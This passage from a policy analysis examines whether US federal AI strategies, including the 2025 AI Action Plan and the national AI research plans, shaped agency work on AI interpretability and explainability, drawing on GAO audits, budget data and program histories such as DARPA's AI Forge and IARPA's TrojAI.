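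Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed progress on all 103 of the plan's recommendations as of August 27, 2026. It judged seven complete, 54 partly carried out and nine in progress, and could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. The published discussion doesn't mention the hackathon, but it observes that agencies did best where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. AI Forge's agenda is such a document, while a hackathon requires people, systems to attack and several departments willing to share the work.

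The successor to the 2023 research plan hasn't appeared either. NSF published the request for public input in April 2025, and the Action Plan refers three times to a forthcoming plan. In January 2026 the House Science Committee still listed it only as a White House recommendation, and nothing indicates that OSTP has published it since. The 2023 update therefore remains the most recent in the series. In it, the council asked for explanations of large models' outputs but not for reverse-engineering. The recommendation to prioritize interpretability in the next plan can't take effect until that plan is published.

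In August 2026 the White House published a strategy for science and technology in national security, as Congress requires after each new National Security Strategy. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) reports that the strategy names 15 critical technology areas and lists 12 subfields under AI, including "interpretability and control". A presidential memorandum on AI in national security had left out interpretability two months earlier.

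The listing creates few obligations. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) calls for agencies to include a "dedicated focus" on each critical area in their research, but the area is AI and autonomy as a whole, so an agency could meet this expectation with robotics research. Research budget priorities for fiscal year 2028 are in a separate memorandum. OSTP and the National Security Council are also to coordinate more detailed strategies for each technology, so a document on AI may follow, separate from the promised research plan.

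### Money, time and access

Commentators disagreed about whether the Action Plan took interpretability seriously. ARI, an advocacy group, described "a call for major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, listed interpretability among the "high-stakes gaps" that the plan overlooks. Both accounts overstate, because the plan has a clear passage on interpretability, but that passage contains only three of about a hundred recommendations and gives no funding amount, which is hard to call a major investment.

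If the council funded one AI Forge project for each of the five interpretability challenges at the first-cycle limit of $1.5 million, it would spend $7.5 million, less than NSF's single $9 million grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric. Two cycles of that size a year would bring annual spending to $15 million, which would be a lot for academic interpretability but very little compared with what the eight companies at the workshop can spend. A $1.5 million award would be generous for an individual group, at about eleven times what Yao's NSF award for mechanistic interpretability provides in a year.

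The money lasts only 12 months, though, while a team in DARPA's earlier program received roughly the same amount per year, on average, for about four years. A university can hardly recruit a postdoctoral researcher and finish a new project within a year, so the format favors groups that already have the people and a half-finished idea. The argument for short awards is that models change quickly, and a method designed for the models of 2026 may be out of date by 2030. Short awards also let the council drop weak projects before spending much on them. They are a good way to turn known methods into tools, which is much of what "operational" implies, but are less suited to producing the "breakthroughs" named in the Action Plan.

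Raj Korpan objected in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* that the administration was "gutting" NSF while relying on it for interpretable AI and much else. DARPA's leading role partly shields AI Forge from cuts to NSF. But short projects depend on laboratories and doctoral students that other funders, often NSF in American computer science, have supported for years. If NSF's ordinary grants shrink, AI Forge will have fewer prepared research groups to choose from.

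Access to models may be the biggest constraint. DARPA promises university researchers "frontier-scale compute and models", and it tells companies on its program page that taking part will build their credibility in national security and help them shape how the government verifies AI. For the first cycle, however, GovSignals tells applicants to estimate the computing or "model credits" they need. Such credits normally pay for a model's answers, not for access to its internals. A team studying causal mechanisms would need that access, though one studying long-horizon failures could work from the answers alone.

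The open-source requirement makes special arrangements harder, because a company that guards its weights will hesitate to let academics publish what they find in them. Open-weight models are the obvious alternative. The Action Plan noted that rigorous academic experiments often need a model's weights and training data, and it encouraged companies to release open-weight models. The Next Web reported that the August 2026 strategy doesn't mention them, although its lists of subfields are explicitly not comprehensive. Eight frontier companies helped choose AI Forge's challenges, but the agenda doesn't commit any of them to giving a university team access to a model's internals.

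## Did naming a priority change what agencies did?

DARPA quotes the AI Action Plan as its mandate for AI Forge. The other programs have no such clear trail, and agencies were already paying for AI research before the first national plan came out. To conclude that naming understandable AI as a priority changed what agencies did, one has to accept four claims:

1. Agencies had a duty to act on the document, or received money to do so.
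2. They acted.
3. What they did served the kind of understanding that the document described.
4. They would not have done it anyway.

A document that imposes no duty and provides no money might still have some influence, because officials sometimes follow optional advice. But an agency that acted with neither presumably had its own reasons, so it is more likely that it would have acted without the document.

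### Duties and money

The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 current AI requirements for federal agencies that apply to the whole government or affect all of it. These come from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. Neither the national research plans nor the AI Action Plan is among those sources.

The list includes the duty to prioritize AI research, but that duty covers AI in general. Executive Order 13960, by contrast, requires civilian agencies to make their own AI understandable, though it came with no funding.

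*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) examined whether agencies had asked Congress for money to carry out the later rules, Executive Order 14110 and M-24-10. In their budget requests for fiscal year 2025, 65% of agencies did not ask for AI funding specifically. Those that did requested an average of $270,000 to run the office of their chief AI officer, roughly enough for one or two people. The Department of Defense was the big exception, with a proposed $435 million for its chief AI office. Of the publicly named chief AI officers, 89% already had another senior job.

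Wang and colleagues acknowledge that budget uncertainty may explain some of the missing requests. Still, 28 of the 42 agencies that filed compliance plans named barriers to using AI responsibly, and shortages of resources and expertise were among the most common.

Research agencies were in a better position to act on a named priority. DARPA, IARPA and NSF already had research budgets, so they could follow a research plan without new money. They still needed a reason to choose one subject over another, which a plan might provide.

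### What the audits found

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, by Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), is the most detailed study of the early orders. They divided Executive Orders 13859 and 13960 and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that the government had met each one. Where a requirement was vague, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

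| | Verified as done | Not done | Unknown | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 13859 | 9 | 1 | 13 | 23 |
| Executive Order 13960 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 7 | 26 | 45 |

Agencies verifiably met 27% of the requirements. The true share could be as high as 84%, if they met every requirement in the "unknown" column without publishing anything about it. The study is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of inaction.

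Across the two executive orders and the statute, Lawrence and colleagues could verify implementation of about the same share of requirements with deadlines (7 of 26, or 27%) as without (5 of 19, or 26%). They report that agencies did better with deadlines under the executive orders alone, but the government met none of the statute's four deadlines.

Even when compliance with a requirement is verified, agencies may have done little to meet it. Executive Order 13859 led to a requirement that agencies with regulatory powers publish plans for regulating AI. Of the 41 agencies that researchers identified as probably covered, five had published a plan. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 relevant statutes and ten regulatory barriers in its plan. The Department of Energy also counts as having complied, although it wrote "None" in every section.

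GAO can ask agencies for internal documents, so its audits depend less on what agencies choose to publish. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 23 large civilian agencies. Ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. GAO made 35 recommendations for meeting the remaining requirements.

The unfinished task that matters most for understandable AI is the plan to fix or retire systems that fall short of Executive Order 13960. GAO recommended that at least six agencies write one, including Commerce, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and all six recommendations were still open in mid-2024. According to GAO, agencies had carried out only four of its 35 recommendations by July 2025. Based on GAO's descriptions, one of the four concerned a schedule for OMB guidance, two concerned staff rotation, and one concerned a plan for regulating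 private AI. So more than three years after the order's timetable ended, GAO had not credited any of the six agencies with a finished fix-or-retire plan.

The record on Executive Order 14110 looks much better. Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI tracked 21 requirements due in the first 90 days and verified 11 as complete and eight as in progress. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), all 13 requirements that auditors selected had been fully met. However, GAO selected them from more than 100 and included only those with clear deliverables, which are the easiest to complete and check.

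Wang and colleagues also found a large improvement. By October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had published a compliance plan or a statement that they didn't use AI, compared with 12% for the earlier plans on regulating AI. The two groups differ because the earlier one included many small regulators, but the improvement is even larger among the 15 Cabinet departments alone. Three had published the earlier plan, and all 15 published the later one.

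Agencies did much better the second time because the 2023 order assigned tasks more clearly and the White House paid closer attention to whether agencies finished them. Outside scrutiny may also have helped. The researchers first released their results in December 2022, in Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. At least eight agencies then posted an inventory of their AI or an explanation for not having one. Lawrence and colleagues don't claim credit for this, but the timing suggests that being publicly listed as laggards moved some agencies more than the earlier order had.

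Agencies still tend not to follow guidance that lacks that kind of attention. In April 2026, GAO reported that agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, although White House guidance called for it (Lyskawa (2026), in *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements*).

### Compliance with what?

None of these audits tested whether anyone understood a model. Lawrence and colleagues did not score the nine principles of Executive Order 13960 individually, so their figures don't show whether agencies' AI was "sufficiently understandable". The 13 requirements GAO reviewed from the 2023 order covered councils, guidance and hiring. The few provisions of that order on explaining or appealing decisions had later deadlines than the 21 requirements that Stanford HAI tracked.

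The research programs came closer to the stated priority, some more than others. DARPA's Explainable AI program gave users explanations, as the 2016 plan had called for. TrojAI looked for sabotage, and its best detectors seldom showed how a model worked. NSF asked for ways to inspect models' internal logic, but its first round of funding went mostly to other approaches to safety.

Spending would be a better measure than a handful of programs, but federal budget data don't separate explainability from other AI research. The main source is the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress. It breaks funding down by agency, year and 12 subject areas, including AI, robotics, cybersecurity and software quality. For fiscal year 2026 the president requested $7.8 billion for computing research,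 including $2.8 billion for AI. In its overview of the AI area, the council mentions foundational methods, collaboration between people and AI, security, data sets and standards, but not explainability or interpretability.

Some research on understanding models may fall under other headings, such as cybersecurity, and some may not appear under AI at all. IARPA takes part in the overall program, but the National Science and Technology Council does not list it or its parent office among the agencies reporting AI investments. A successor to TrojAI might therefore add nothing to the $2.8 billion.

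The government's own progress reports don't show whether naming a priority changed what agencies did. NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress Report* emphasizes "remarkable growth" in AI research funding. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, the report puts the funding request at $3.1 billion, including $1.9 billion for "Core AI", and gives examples of agencies' work under each of the 2023 plan's nine strategies. The examples show that the work exists, but not whether there is more of it than before.

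To estimate a plan's effect on spending, an analyst would need something like

effect = (E₁ − E₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where E is spending on explainability before (0) and after (1) the plan, and C is spending on a similar subject that the plan did not mention. Suppose explainability rose from $40 million to $70 million, while the comparison subject rose from $40 million to $60 million. The plan's effect would be about $10 million, not $30 million, because most of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

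The public budget categories don't supply the figures for E. Even with those figures, choosing a comparison would be hard because the research plans cover almost every branch of AI. These data therefore can't show whether explainability's share of AI research has risen or fallen since 2016, or whether the revocation of Executive Order 14110 affected it. They also can't show whether a new program such as AI Forge adds to the total or replaces other work on the same subject.

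### Which came first?

Dates are the best available evidence on whether agencies would have acted anyway.

| Program | First public steps | Previous plan | Next plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainable AI (DARPA) | Solicitation, August 2016 | None | Two months later |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | Meeting for applicants, February 2019; solicitation, May 2019 | 28 months before the meeting | Four months after the meeting |
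| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | Solicitation, February 2023 | 44 months earlier | Three months later |
| AI Forge (DARPA, NSF and CAISI) | Workshop, January 2026; launch, June 2026 | Six months before the workshop | None yet |

The 2016 plan could not have caused DARPA's Explainable AI program, which DARPA had formulated in 2015. If either influenced the other, the program probably influenced the plan, since a DARPA official sat on the task force that wrote it.

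TrojAI and the NSF program both came after the October 2016 plan, so it could have influenced them. But the order of events is very weak evidence that the plan caused either program, because every program started since then also came after it. The gaps are also long. The NSF solicitation came more than six years after the plan, much longer than an official acting on the plan would probably have needed to write it. The 2019 update is a likelier influence on the NSF program, but it came out 44 months before the solicitation.

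The published 2019 update came out too late to have prompted TrojAI's solicitation, and the published 2023 update came out too late to have prompted NSF's. Drafts of the updates could still have influenced the programs, or been influenced by them, without leaving any public record. Work on the 2019 update began in August 2018, six months before IARPA announced TrojAI, and officials from the research agencies help write these plans.

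In their final report on TrojAI, Reese and colleagues write that IARPA started the program because it expected AI models to become more powerful and more deeply integrated into critical systems, which would create new ways to attack them. Their short history of the program doesn't mention any White House plan. They also explain that TrojAI could take on large language models because in February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, one of the first such models whose weights researchers could obtain. Meta's decision therefore changed TrojAI's work in a way that can't be shown for any of the research plans.

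### Records, cover or a common cause

Plans may mostly record what agencies are already doing. DARPA's first program fits this reading well. The National Science and Technology Council acknowledged in the 2019 update that a review by the agencies had informed the text. A plan based on such a review will resemble the agencies' programs whether or not it influences them.

Another view is that plans give officials a shared vocabulary and a way to justify their projects. A program manager with an unusual idea can point to a line in a White House document when a superior asks why the agency should pay for it. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it for explainability. The nearest example comes from the required inventories of AI uses, in which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported 36, most of the Commerce Department's total. Lawrence and colleagues suggest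 that it may have used the requirement to show why its AI work deserved more money, which it later received.

The evidence for shared vocabulary is stronger, but shared vocabulary sometimes makes a plan look more influential than it was. In its 2026 supplement, the council wrote that the $2.8 billion request for AI research "supports the priorities outlined in America's AI Action Plan". But the president sent that budget to Congress on May 2, 2025, and the White House didn't publish the Action Plan until July 23. The council was describing an existing budget in the new plan's terms, and the plan can't have shaped the request unless budget officials had worked from early drafts.

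The remaining possibility is that plans and programs both follow the research field. When researchers discover that someone can hide a backdoor in a network, plan writers and program managers hear about it at about the same time. This would explain why two of the solicitations came out only weeks or months before an update. The explanation fits TrojAI best. The NSF program also had a private partner, Open Philanthropy, so NSF had at least one reason to act that did not depend on a White House plan.

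These readings are compatible, and different ones may be right about different programs. For programs before 2025, the common cause seems the most likely explanation, and the plans seem to have served partly as a record.

### The case for AI Forge

AI Forge is the strongest case for a direct effect, because DARPA quotes the Action Plan and talked to its authors.

The quotation alone is worth less than it seems, because quoting a mandate is free. Suppose that 95% of programs caused by a plan would quote it, and that 60% of programs that would have gone ahead anyway would quote it too. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should then raise the probability that the plan was the cause only to

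0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%.

The match in details is more persuasive. The White House had named three agencies and three subjects, and less than a year later those agencies launched a program on exactly those subjects. It is hard to believe they would have chosen the same combination on their own. The plan very likely determined who took part and how they divided the subject, and probably also the timing.

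It is less clear whether the Action Plan led to more research on understanding models. DARPA had funded explainable AI since 2017, and NSF was already funding work on model internals. One of AI Forge's robustness challenges, on backdoors and corrupted training data, continues research that IARPA had supported for years. Without the plan, these agencies might have spent similar sums on similar questions in separate programs. If AI Forge's money comes out of other AI research at DARPA, the plan has mostly rearranged the work, though a joint program could still be more useful than several separate ones.

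### What officials, scholars and advocates expect from a strategy

White House officials have made fairly modest claims for the research plans. In his 2019 cover letter, Michael Kratsios presented the plan as a guide to the overall portfolio. He also wanted agencies to keep reviewing their priorities to avoid needlessly duplicating what industry was funding. On this view, a plan succeeds if agencies coordinate better, even if the plan didn't lead to any particular program.

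The best evidence for this view is organizational. The National Science and Technology Council wrote in 2019 that it had set up a framework of three groups to carry out the 2016 plan's recommendation that agencies work together. One of them, the Select Committee on AI, dates from 2018 and so could be a result of the plan. But GAO dates the subcommittee that does the committee's operational work to May 2016, five months before the plan came out, so part of the framework was already in place.

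Officials have been less willing to specify what each agency must do. In 2023 GAO recommended that the White House science office tell agencies which of them had to write plans for regulating AI. The office disagreed, and as of July 2024 GAO had received no update.

Lawrence and colleagues think that this kind of vagueness is a large part of the problem. In their account, agencies lack the technical staff and committed leaders to carry out White House instructions, but mostly don't resist them. An unclear instruction makes matters worse because each agency first has to work out whether it applies. The improvement after 2023, when the instructions were clearer and the White House followed up, is good evidence for this view. The researchers don't rule out other explanations. For instance, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 after losing the 2020 election, and agencies may have doubted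 that it would last, although it did.

This theory explains compliance better than it explains research. NSF and DARPA have plenty of technical staff, so if they neglected a subject that a plan had named, a lack of capacity can't be the reason. They may have preferred other subjects.

Outside groups that wanted more from the plans asked for someone to be responsible. MITRE, for example, had wanted a lead agency for each outcome. The White House didn't do this in 2019, but the Action Plan's three recommendations on interpretability allow a small test of the idea:

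| Recommendation | Who is responsible | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology development program | DARPA leads, with two partners | Launched in June 2026 |
| Priority in the next research plan | No agency named in the recommendation | No plan published |
| Hackathon | Five federal bodies, with no leader named | No public sign of it |

The only recommendation with a named leader is also the only one with a visible result. Three cases can't prove much, and DARPA had other advantages, including a research budget and long experience running similar programs. The hackathon might not have happened even with a named leader if that agency lacked money or expertise.
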